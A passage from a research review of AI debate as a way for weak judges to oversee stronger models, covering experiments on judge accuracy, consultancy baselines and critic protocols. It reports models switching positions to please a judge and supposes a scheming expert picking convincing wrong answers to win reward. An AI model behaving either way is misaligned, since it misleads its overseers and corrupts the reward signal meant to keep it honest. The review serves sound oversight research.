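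The judge's own opinions could explain both findings. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose the same position in about 85% of its verdicts on a given question, whichever debater defended it. The debating models also seem to have agreed with each other on many of the dilemmas, such as those that set keeping a promise against obeying the law. If the judge shared their views, a model defending its belief was usually defending what the judge already thought. A model on the other side could then write better arguments and still lose. Because the questions have no agreed right answers, the experiment cannot show whether sincere debaters would correct a judge who starts out wrong.

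More persuasive debaters did not consistently gain more from arguing for what they believed. In debates where the two sides took turns, the difference in persuasiveness between arguing for and against a belief was relatively small for both o3, the strongest debater, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the weaker ones. Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 were about equally persuasive when defending their beliefs. But o3 ranked well above Claude overall, mainly because it was much better at arguing against its beliefs, a skill that would also help a debater lie.

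Carro and colleagues also described to models a judge whose outlook conflicted with the models' beliefs, then let them choose which position to defend. The models often switched to the position the judge seemed likely to prefer. Without that description, they rarely switched. In the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, debaters choose their own answers, so a debater rewarded for winning might learn to choose what the judge wants to hear. Irving and colleagues hoped that an opponent would keep this strategy from winning, but the models in Carro and colleagues' study switched even when they knew they would face an opponent.

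### Beyond the debaters tested

The debaters in all these experiments were trained with RLHF, which rewards honesty among other things. This may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues found that on exam questions and similar tasks, debaters often conceded or pointed out the errors in their own wrong solutions, and better instructions did not solve the problem. The researchers chose QuALITY partly because its stories contain enough plausible quotations for both sides that debaters rarely concede. Even on QuALITY, some of the measured advantage of arguing for the correct answer may come from the models' reluctance or inability to lie well.

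Debate training would probably remove this handicap early, because a debater that concedes always loses. The dishonest side could then improve faster than the honest side, as it did when Khan and colleagues selected more persuasive consultants. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the experiments with models trained to be helpful but not honest, which would show how much of the honest side's advantage remains.

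The debaters also covered a limited range of skill. Based on the ratings in Khan and colleagues' human test, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 would beat GPT-3.5 with best-of-16 in about 76% of debates. A trained debater might beat GPT-4-Turbo by a wider margin, and the trend is weak evidence about debaters that far outside the tested range.

Models in 2026 are also much better at persuading people than earlier AI systems, which were no more persuasive than humans on average. In the first experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, elite debaters raised people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 percentage points, and AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more. The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI to messages of human length and speed, it did no better than elite debaters who had received extra coaching.

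A word limit might therefore remove much of this persuasive power in a debate, and an equally skilled opponent might counter some of the rest. Neither would ensure that the honest side benefits more. The 2026 experiments cannot show which side would benefit more, because their questions had no right answers.

The kind of skill a debater gains may matter more than the amount. Khan and colleagues' stronger debaters were better at quoting the story, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Once both debaters reliably find the best passages, they can improve only by arguing better, and in the same study arguments helped the dishonest side more. Judge accuracy could therefore rise with debater skill at first and fall later, but none of these experiments included debaters strong enough to reveal such a turning point.

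## Does debate help when the judge sees the same evidence?

In the experiments with hidden stories, the debaters may have helped the judge mainly by finding the right passage, as a search tool could, rather than by exposing flaws in each other's reasoning. When the question is about a proof or a program, there may be no text to search. To separate the two effects, researchers gave the judge everything the debaters could see. In most of these tests, debate helped the judge little or not at all. Some experiments from 2026 found clear gains, but only where one of the experts was much better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers.

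### Finding the passage

Khan and colleagues' model judge did best when the debaters could only quote the story and not argue about it. Extra rounds also did not make model judges in that study more accurate, which Kenton and colleagues take as another sign that the debaters helped mostly by retrieving evidence. Debaters can't rebut each other until the second round, so rebuttals can't have contributed much.

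Debaters still help the judge by finding evidence when a source is too long for the judge to read. But this is no reason to expect debate to help with a proof that the judge can read in full and still not understand.

### Early tests on public benchmarks

Before settling on stories hidden from the judge, Khan and colleagues tried debates in which the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge on ten public question sets, including MMLU. On nine of the ten, the judge was less accurate after a debate than a single copy of GPT-4 using the best of four ordinary prompting methods. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common falsehoods.

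GPT-4 already answered more than 70% of these questions correctly without help, which left little room for improvement. Khan and colleagues therefore tried GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. GPT-4 scored below 40% on it. The researchers give no debate figures for GPQA, but they observed that the debaters did not know enough to argue persuasively for either answer.

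Khan and colleagues also had Claude 2 judge debates between copies of GPT-4, a stronger model. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better than when it answered alone. They suspected that it could not weigh the arguments well enough, and suggested trying again with the next generation of models.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first large test of this kind, with 128 questions from each of nine tasks and about five million calls to language models. On three of the tasks, only the debaters could see a text:

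- QuALITY, the questions about stories
- BoolQ, yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles
- a version of GPQA in which the debaters could quote from an expert's explanation of the right answer

The five closed tasks, which hid nothing from the judge, were MMLU, TruthfulQA, ordinary GPQA, school mathematics and formal logic. For the mathematics task, a model wrote 32 short programs per problem, and the researchers kept one that gave the right result and one that didn't. For the logic task, the wrong answer was a correct chain of reasoning with "is" and "is not" swapped. The ninth task, MMMU, used college-level questions with images that everyone could see.

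Gemini Pro 1.5 served as both the debaters and the consultants, who argued for answers the researchers had assigned. Debates lasted three rounds, with best-of-4 sampling for each argument. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images.

Debate led to higher accuracy than consultancy on all nine tasks. The difference on the image task is described as significant in the study's main text but not in an appendix. The comparison with judges who answered alone was much less favourable to debate.

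| Judge | Debate compared with no help, hidden text | Debate compared with no help, closed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse |

On the image task, Gemini Pro 1.5 did about as well after debates as alone (p = 0.11). On the hidden-text tasks, every judge, even a weak model, did best when it could read the text itself rather than rely on a debate.

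Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from any protocol. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself, so on closed tasks it had no disadvantage for debate to make up. They regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges, and debate helped these two little or not at all on closed tasks. Even the significant result for GPT-3.5 is weak, because a Bonferroni correction for comparisons across four judges would require a p value below 0.0125.

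On closed tasks, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were about as accurate when judging debates as when answering alone. Much of debate's lead over consultancy must therefore have come from consultants making these judges less accurate, which is unsurprising because half of the consultants argue for the wrong answer.

### Changes that made no difference

Kenton and colleagues varied the set-up to see whether debate would help more. Cutting debates and consultancies from three rounds to one had no significant effect, and neither did showing the judge six worked examples or letting the debaters take turns instead of writing at the same time. Judges often favoured one answer position, especially in debates, but judging every question with the answers in both orders did not change their average accuracy.

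Asking the judge to reason in writing before its verdict either had no effect on its accuracy or reduced it. This was surprising because written reasoning usually helps language models with hard questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that works through the problem itself may pay less attention to the debaters' better reasoning.

To find out why debates failed, they read 24 closed-task debates in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, chose the wrong answer. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error, and the honest debater had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The 12 failures on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer. In two, the judge overlooked part of the question, and in another two the honest debater argued badly. In one, the judge made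 a logical error, and the last could not be settled without outside information.

In Khan and colleagues' debates about stories hidden from the judge, the usual problem was that the honest debater chose poor quotations. On the logic problems, the judge often had the refutation but did not use it. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is partly because developers train models far more to answer questions than to judge debates. Some training in judging might therefore help, but they did not test this.

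### Wrong programs and wrong tests

In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported mostly negative results with newer models on programming tasks and ARC-AGI puzzles. In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The debaters were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, and their judges were the smaller GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B. The debaters wrote their own solutions, and the judge could accept or reject each one. Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. In nearly every condition, judges did at least as well when they saw the solutions without any arguments.

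The worst failures came when both GPT-5 debaters had written faulty programs. The judge was then right 11% of the time after debates and 62% after consultancies. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that when two confident debaters answer each other's objections, the judge concludes that one of them must be right.

But when Elasky and colleagues later reviewed all 1,140 programming tasks in the original dataset, they flagged 646 for problems such as ambiguous instructions or faulty tests. One task was to produce a series of dates that included both the start and the end date. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten dates, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them. Elasky and colleagues now blame such faults for the high rate of false acceptances in the earlier work. The faults can't explain all of the negative results,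 though. Each dataset accounted for eight of the 16 comparisons, so at least three of debate's 11 losses were on ARC-AGI, where a solution is correct only if it matches the target grid.

### A critic who may agree

In their next study, Elasky and colleagues used proposer-critic debate. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic says whether it agrees and why. Both then write two rounds of speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. In the comparison condition, open consultancy, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic. The researchers also tested shorter versions, in which the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's opening statement.

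The experiments used 976 programming-contest problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI. In all five pairs of models, the debater solved more problems alone than the judge did. The gap was small on programming, where the weakest judge solved 52% and its debater 65%, but large on the puzzles. For example, the judge Gemini 3 Flash solved 12.5% of the puzzles, while its debater, Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved 62.5%.

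Accuracy is a misleading score for this task. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who accepts everything is right 70% of the time without catching a single error. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", one first calculates

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the label "correct", a hit is a correct solution the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong solution the judge accepts, and a miss is a correct solution the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The judge who accepts everything has an F1 of 140/170, or 0.82, for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", which gives a macro-F1 of 0.41. A judge who accepts 65 of the 70 correct solutions and 10 of the 30 wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 0.81.

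The table shows the judges' macro-F1 under each format, as reported in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026), which describes the same experiments. The last column is the critic's own score for agreeing or disagreeing with the proposer, calculated from the counts in the original study.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Solution only | Solution and defence | Solution and critique | Full debate | Critic itself |
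|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

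Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the first three pairs and made no significant difference for the other two, where the data rule out a gain of more than about three to five points. There were only 120 puzzles, so the sizes of the gains on them are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus pair runs from 6 to 26 points.

A commenter on the June account, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that macro-F1 might favour debate. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept everything, which lowers their macro-F1 even if they are no worse at telling right from wrong. Elasky and colleagues replied with other measures. The gains in plain accuracy were smaller than in macro-F1 but still significant, at 7.6 points for the large Qwen pair and about 11 points for each of the pairs on puzzles.

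### When the critic is worth hearing

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says instead of just repeating it.

The table supports the condition about the critic's ability. In the three pairs that gained, the critic scored 12 to 20 points higher than a judge shown only the solution. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic scored lower than the judge, and in the small Qwen pair, the two scored almost the same. Checking a solution was easier for the models than producing one in all five pairs, so that difference can't explain why only three gained.

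To measure checking, the researchers had Claude Opus read transcripts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as running the program by hand on an example. The percentages they report cover only correct verdicts. In the three pairs that gained, the judges checked 91% to 100% of the time after full debates. The gpt-oss judge checked 82% of the time after consultancies but only 31% after debates, and the small Qwen judge's rate fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified Claude's labels, so the exact percentages may be off, but a drop as large as the one for gpt-oss is unlikely to be an artefact.

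Two programming debates illustrate the difference. One problem asks for a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total, or for the answer "No" if no such tree exists. The proposer's program answered "No" only for totals below *n*, although the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the large Qwen pair's judge accepted the program after checking that it worked on the examples from the problem statement. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge rederived that minimum, tested three nodes with a total of 3, and saw that the program would build a tree with a total of 5 instead of answering "No".

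In a debate between gpt-oss models, the proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, but the right answer was 1. The critic named this input but misstated the program's output. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for 0 and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The judges that gained were less independent than their checking rates suggest. In each of these pairs, the judge's score after a debate was within about three points of the critic's own, so the judge added almost nothing to the critic's opinion. Elasky and colleagues also found that the large Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it labelled correctly, fell from 0.88 when the critic was right to 0.47 when it was wrong. Part of the fall must be due to difficulty, because critics get the harder problems wrong, but the researchers still suspect that the judges were mostly rubber-stamping the critic.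 The high checking rates are consistent with this because they cover only correct verdicts.

This may also help explain why Kenton and colleagues found so little benefit from debate. Their debaters argued for assigned answers, so the judge couldn't infer that an answer was true from a debater's defense of it and had to assess the arguments. A critic that is free to agree reveals its opinion by agreeing or objecting, and a weak judge can benefit from a strong critic's opinion without understanding the reasons for it.

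### What a false acceptance costs

When the judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, accepting a wrong solution is more harmful than rejecting a correct one. It reinforces the reasoning that produced the wrong solution, whereas a mistaken rejection only withholds a reward the model should have received.

Debate improved on consultancy mainly by reducing false acceptances, which fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all verdicts for the large Qwen pair, from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini and from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus. False rejections were rare under both. The large Qwen pair's proposer was right 74% of the time, so about 19% of the accepted solutions were wrong after consultancies and 11% after debates. A model trained on the debate verdicts would receive fewer rewards for wrong solutions, but still a substantial number.

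The comparison changes when the judge sees only the solution. Opus 4.5 was then too strict. It rejected many correct solutions and accepted wrong ones in 16.0% of its verdicts, a lower rate than after debates. The critic mainly helped this judge by reassuring it about correct solutions that it could not have found itself. The other two judges accepted fewer wrong solutions after debates than under either alternative.

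### One critique or several rounds

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. For the three pairs that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with and without the later speeches on 94% to 99% of problems. This would be expected if the judges were mainly adopting the critic's opinion, because the opening statement already contains it. Stopping after the opening statement also cost about a quarter to a half as much per problem.

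Adding a second independent consultant is not enough by itself to help the judge. On programming tasks, two consultants each wrote and defended a separate solution, and neither examined the other's. The large Qwen judge did not do significantly better than with one consultant, and the small Qwen judge did worse.

It would be premature to drop rebuttals altogether. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment had a weak judge score many solutions to the same problem, then checked whether the solutions it rated highest were correct. This test is closer to the goal of training. Adding a critic improved the judge's choices overall. Letting the proposer answer the critic improved them further on programming and ARC-AGI puzzles, but made them worse on proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so the results justify further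 testing of rebuttals but don't establish their value.

### How far five pairs can go

With only five pairs, a pattern that fits is easy to find. A measure unrelated to debate would have a one in ten chance of ranking the three successful pairs above the other two. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis that fits their data, not an established law. Both of their conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone.

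General capability is another possible explanation. The Gemini and Opus pairs were the most capable and the only ones that worked on puzzles. A strong model is likely to be both a good critic and a careful judge, so the two conditions may just be signs of overall ability. Both models in each of the five pairs came from the same family. A judge from another family might notice errors that a related critic misses, or might find the critic's arguments harder to follow.

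A better test is to change only the judge, which avoids comparing different model families. For the large Qwen pair, the researchers kept the same debates but replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model that had written the arguments. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3 because the consultancy score rose from 0.69 to 0.81 while the debate score hardly moved. This supports the idea that a critic helps only to the extent that it is better than the judge at working out the answer.

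Debate's lead in the same test depended heavily on the baseline. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and look for its own counterexample, which sometimes led the 35B judge to invent bugs in correct programs. With simpler instructions, its consultancy score rose to 0.77 and debate's lead shrank to 7 points. With both the stronger judge and the simpler instructions, the lead was 2 points and no longer significant.

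In the June update, Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics for the two Qwen pairs and the gpt-oss pair. Debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of task and models, including gpt-oss on mathematics. But the gpt-oss judge scored 0.75 on mathematics both after a debate and when it saw only the solution, and 0.68 after a consultancy, so debate came out ahead only because the consultant's one-sided defence lowered the judge's accuracy. The small Qwen judge did best with the solution alone. Debate beat both baselines only for the large Qwen pair, whose judge scored about 5 points higher than with the solution alone.

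The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also objected that this protocol is "a scaffolded grader", meaning a marking system with an extra model to help it, rather than real debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. They told the critic that it and the proposer could both win if it agreed with a correct solution, so it had no incentive to mislead the judge. A judge that mostly adopts the critic's opinion does well under those conditions, but would have little protection against a deceptive critic.

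## Is beating a single assigned adviser a fair test?

Most debate experiments compare debate with a single adviser who is assigned the right or the wrong answer with equal probability, and judges are usually more accurate with debate. Critics object that an adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. When researchers count only the sessions in which the adviser defends the answer it would have chosen itself, judges are often at least as accurate as after debates, but they also accept many more of the adviser's mistakes.

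### Why the consultant is wrong half the time

Consultancy imitates the worst case of RLHF, in which raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones. A coin toss decides whether the expert argues for the right answer or a wrong one, so the judge learns nothing from the expert's recommendation alone.

Assigning the adviser's answers also makes scores easier to compare, as a researcher who had worked on the debate and consultancy experiments explained in a comment on Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), an essay that criticizes the baseline. If a model chooses its own answers and is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by believing everything it says, without supervising it at all. Assigning the answers prevents this. The researcher had never meant the protocol as a practical way to get answers. Later studies kept it, including *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* and Carro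 and colleagues' 2026 experiments.

### An adviser who is usually right

If an adviser is right on 85% of questions, a judge who always believes it will also be right 85% of the time. A judge who always believes an assigned consultant would be right 50% of the time.

Judges in many debate experiments score below 85%. Michael and colleagues' judges scored 84% after debates between people, and Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo judge scored 76%. When GPT-4-Turbo could read the story in Khan and colleagues' experiment, it answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. Someone who asked the model for the answer when it had the story, and believed the reply, might have scored higher than even the experiment's human judges, who scored 88% after debates.

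Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, call this strategy OpenTrust and note that it involves no oversight. It does well because current models are mostly truthful. In a quick test on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the right answer more than 90% of the time. In their view, the fact that debate usually beats consultancy shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

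People who question a model sometimes do worse than they would by accepting its answers. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four, and participants knew it was right most of the time. They scored 55% on their own and 71% after questioning the model, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by always accepting its answer.

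Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy overall, but they helped on the questions the model got wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed Bowman and colleagues' experiment, in which people with an assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the assistant were less likely to be right, possibly because they talked longer about harder questions. But much of the gain could have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and believing the model when they didn't. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

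### Letting the expert choose

Roger proposes open consultancy as a stronger baseline. The expert picks an answer and justifies it, and a non-expert judge estimates how likely the answer is to be right. That estimate is the expert's reward during training. After training, the expert's choice is final and no judge reviews it. Roger notes that ordinary RLHF already works much like this, because raters tend to reward answers they find convincing.

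The argument allows for a scheming expert, one that secretly works against its supervisor. Let R be how convincing the expert can make the right answer, and W how convincing it can make the wrong one. Roger reasons that an expert that knows both values and wants the reward will choose the right answer whenever R is greater than W. Assigned consultancy also beats guessing only when R is greater than W, so letting the expert choose loses little. If R equals W, a scheming expert could pick the wrong answer every time, while assigned consultancy would be right half the time. But Roger says the supervisor might as well toss a coin in that case instead of consulting anyone.

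Open consultancy could even beat debate if the judge is erratic. Suppose the convincingness of each case varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0.1 for right answers and −0.1 for wrong ones. In a debate, a judge who compares one case for each answer will find the right one more convincing only about 56% of the time, assuming that hearing the two cases side by side does not change how convincing either is. In open consultancy, an expert that cannot predict the random part does best by always choosing the right answer.

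Letting the expert choose which answer to defend also helps with questions that need a long calculation. The expert can do the calculation and defend the result, whereas an expert assigned a different answer can't support it with honest working.

One commenter objected that how convincing a case is depends on the protocol. A judge who hears only one side might accept a plausible argument that √3 is rational as readily as one that it is irrational, while a judge who hears both has to choose between them. So R isn't guaranteed to be greater than W in consultancy, and if W is greater, an expert that is free to choose which answer to defend will always defend the wrong one.

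The researcher who had defended the coin toss replied that debate can have the same advantages. Training can reward a model for choosing answers that win debates, so open consultancy should be compared with debate in which the model also chooses its answer. Roger agreed.

### Open consultancy against open debate

Kenton and colleagues compared prompted versions of open consultancy and open debate by re-sorting their existing transcripts. For open consultancy, they kept only the sessions in which Gemini Pro 1.5 defended the answer it gave when asked directly. For open debate, they used the same transcripts as for ordinary debate and labelled the debater defending the model's direct answer the protagonist. Overall accuracy is therefore the same in open and ordinary debate.

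| | Hidden text | Closed tasks | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's own choice was right | 88% | 84% | 71% |
| Protocol with the more accurate judges | Open consultancy | About equal for the strongest judge, open consultancy for weaker ones | About equal |

On every type of task, judges sided with the expert's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate. This made them somewhat more accurate when the expert was right but much less accurate when it was wrong. In open consultancy, the expert convinced them about equally well in both cases.

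The first published version of Kenton and colleagues' paper understated how well open consultancy did because the code mistakenly used the judge's preferred answer instead of the expert's. They corrected the results in July 2024.

Their transcripts also show a second problem with the usual baseline. Judges were worse at catching the expert's own mistakes than at catching wrong answers it was assigned to defend. Kenton and colleagues suggest that models make their own mistakes on harder questions, while a coin toss also assigns wrong answers to easy ones. A model may also argue better for a wrong answer it believes than for one it was assigned. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, consultants won more often when they defended positions they believed. So although assigned consultancy makes the adviser wrong too often, it also makes those errors too easy to spot.

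None of this tests Roger's main claim, because the experts gave the answers they thought were right and had not been trained to pick whichever answer would convince the judge.

### Accuracy can hide the expert's mistakes

One protocol can have higher average accuracy while another catches more errors, as this invented example shows. An expert answers 1,000 questions and gets 850 right. In open consultancy, the judge accepts 96% of the expert's right answers and rejects 20% of the wrong ones. In open debate, the judge accepts 86% of the right answers and rejects 60% of the wrong ones.

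| | Always believe | Open consultancy | Open debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 850 | 816 | 731 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Judge's accuracy | 85.0% | 84.6% | 82.1% |
| Wrong answers among those accepted | 15.0% | 12.8% | 7.6% |

Always believing the expert gives the highest accuracy but catches none of the expert's errors. Compared with open consultancy, debate lowers accuracy by ten percentage points when the expert is right and raises it by forty when the expert is wrong, so its overall accuracy is higher only if the expert is right less than 80% of the time. The more often the expert is right, the less its errors affect average accuracy.

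Overall accuracy matters to someone who needs an answer today, but for a reward signal the important measure is how much more reward the expert gets for a right answer than for a wrong one. A judge who believes everything the expert says rewards both equally, so training cannot make the expert more truthful, even though the judge is right 85% of the time. Roger saw this risk in training the judge alongside an open consultant, and advised that the judge rate each case as if a coin toss had picked the consultant's side.

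Accepting a wrong answer also does more damage in training than rejecting a right one, as Elasky and colleagues argue. By that standard, Kenton and colleagues' results favour debate, even where judges were more accurate with open consultancy.

### Measuring the advantage of telling the truth

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measure this difference in reward directly. They have an expert argue for the true answer and, separately, for the false one. If the judge gives the true answer probability p when the expert defends it, and gives the false answer probability q when the expert defends that one, then

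agent score difference = log p − log q

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.6, the difference is 0.29. For a judge who always believes the expert, it is zero. Calculating the difference requires no assumption about how often the expert would choose to lie. The measure also works for a judge who hears no expert, if one imagines rewarding the expert for agreeing with the judge.

The experiment used 100 school mathematics problems with plausible wrong answers. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and the experts were two Claude 3.5 models, with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3. A squared-error score replaced the logarithms to avoid infinite values. It simplifies to 2(p − q) and ranges from −2 to 2. The last column converts each score into the judge's average probability of answering correctly if the expert defended each side equally often.

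| Protocol | Score difference | Average probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 84% to 86% |
| Judge alone | 1.235 | 81% |
| One argument, no questions | 1.229 | 81% |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 57% to 59% |

Debate beat consultancy by at least 25 percentage points, but much of that margin came from consultancy's poor result. The judge did far better when it read one argument than when it could also question the consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues infer that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. They treat the single argument as a simplified version of RLHF, and debate beat that baseline by only 3 to 5 points. This smaller lead is tentative because the experiment used only 100 questions and one judge model.

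Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues reject judge accuracy as a way to compare protocols. But with the squared-error score, their measure ranks protocols in exactly the same order as the judge's average probability on the right answer when a coin toss assigns the sides. Assigning sides by coin toss is therefore a reasonable way to measure whether a protocol rewards truth, though it poorly predicts how accurate a judge would be with an adviser that usually tells the truth.

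### Equal sides, text and computation

A debate also gives the judge an argument for each answer and more text to read, and the expert model does more work than it would as a single consultant. Any of these differences might explain why judges do better with debate.

Double consultancy gives the judge a case for each answer, as debate does, but without replies. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, most of debate's lead disappeared when it was compared with double consultancy. The paper also describes ensembled consultancy, in which the judge rates the two cases in separate sessions and the researchers average the ratings. Averaging corrects for a judge who is too trusting in general, but the judge never compares the two cases.

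The amount of text is easier to control. Kenton and colleagues limited both debaters and consultants to 150 words per turn, so over three rounds two debaters could write 900 words but a consultant only 450. Khan and colleagues avoided this difference by giving consultants twice as many words per turn as debaters. Even then, the judge may not get as much information from a consultancy, because a consultant has no reason to use the extra words on evidence for the other side.

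Debates also use more computation. With two debaters, three rounds and four drafts of every argument, one debate takes 24 drafts. The same computation could produce 24 separate answers from the expert, with the most common one taken as the result. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Huang and colleagues that when models debated to improve their own reasoning, they did no better than this kind of vote with the same number of responses. Comparing debate with a vote is a demanding test of accuracy, but the vote still relies on the expert and cannot catch an error that the model makes consistently.

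The second consultant in Elasky and colleagues' programming tests also controlled for extra computation. Adding it did not significantly help the large Qwen judge, so extra computation alone probably does not explain why debate helped that judge. Both consultants could defend the same wrong answer, which cannot happen in double consultancy.

The table lists what a win for debate would establish in each comparison.

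| Debate does better than | What this would establish |
|---|---|
| An assigned consultant | Judges separate right answers from wrong ones better than with a single advocate |
| The judge alone | Listening to the debaters is worth it |
| Always believing the expert | The judge corrects more of the expert's answers than it spoils |
| Open consultancy, when the expert is wrong | An opponent exposes mistakes the expert really makes |
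| Double consultancy | The debaters' replies help, beyond a case for each side |
| A protocol with equal text or computation | The gain does not come only from more reading or more model calls |

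## Does debate help people who lack expertise or start out wrong?

Two experiments have tested debate on people who lacked expertise in a subject or already had opinions about it. Debate raised their accuracy by about 7 percentage points on claims about COVID-19 and by about 10 points on unfamiliar technologies. Its main benefit over consultancy was that fewer people abandoned a right answer. People who started with a wrong answer corrected it about as often after consultancy as after debate. Language-model judges often reacted differently from people, and some became less accurate after a debate.

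### Why a hidden story is an easy case

In a debate about a hidden story, the judge hasn't read the text but could understand it, so the right quotation can settle the question. This helps explain why people did so well in Michael and colleagues' and Khan and colleagues' experiments. A judge who can't program could read every line of a program and still not know what it does, so quoting it won't help. The debaters have to explain the program, and the judge has to decide whose explanation to trust.

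Judges of these stories also had no prior opinions, because they had never heard of the characters. On familiar topics such as vaccines and climate change, judges may show confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that fits what they already believe. They may then side with whichever debater agrees with them, and a skilled debater could exploit this.

### Non-programmers judging code

In 2024, researchers at New York University tried to create a real gap in expertise by asking people who couldn't program to judge questions about code. The judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which one the function would produce. GPT-4 had written the wrong output. Models argued the question in either a debate or a consultancy. The judge could also search the web.

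Five people who had judged debates for Khan and colleagues took part in two pilots, each with 10 debates and 10 consultancies. In the first pilot, GPT-4-Turbo argued about simple programming exercises. One function counted the sentences that began with the word "I". For the text "Hello world", the output was 0, but the consultant had to defend 1. When the judge asked for evidence, the consultant replied that the function followed an abstract, metaphorical logic. In a debate about another function, the dishonest debater called its own answer implausible. A third judge worked through the function step by step, so the gap in expertise was smaller than the researchers had intended.

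The second pilot used harder problems and switched to Claude 3 Opus. This model refused to help if its instructions hinted at lying, so every such hint was removed. The models also received a record of the program's steps, and another copy of Claude altered the record to support the wrong answer. The lies were still poor. One consultant claimed that 14 is less than 5. Another kept repeating the same evidence whatever the judge asked, and the judge took this as a sign of honesty. That consultant's answer happened to be right, but one defending a wrong answer could have repeated its evidence in the same way.

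The researchers used consultancy partly to check whether the experiment was valid. If models can exploit a gap in expertise, dishonest consultants should often fool the judge. They rarely did, so judges were already accurate after consultancies. The researchers abandoned the project in that form, but they did not count the result as evidence against debate. On easy questions, the models couldn't argue well enough for wrong answers, and on harder ones both sides made too many mistakes. Each pilot also had only 10 sessions of each kind, so one verdict changed the accuracy by 10 percentage points.

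They thought a better test would need models trained to be helpful but not to refuse, which Kenton and colleagues also suggested. It would also need questions that are easy for the models and hard for the judges. Web search did not make up for the judges' lack of expertise, because the judges visited fewer than one site per session on average. One reader of the results suggested that judges could ask both models what to search for.

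### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

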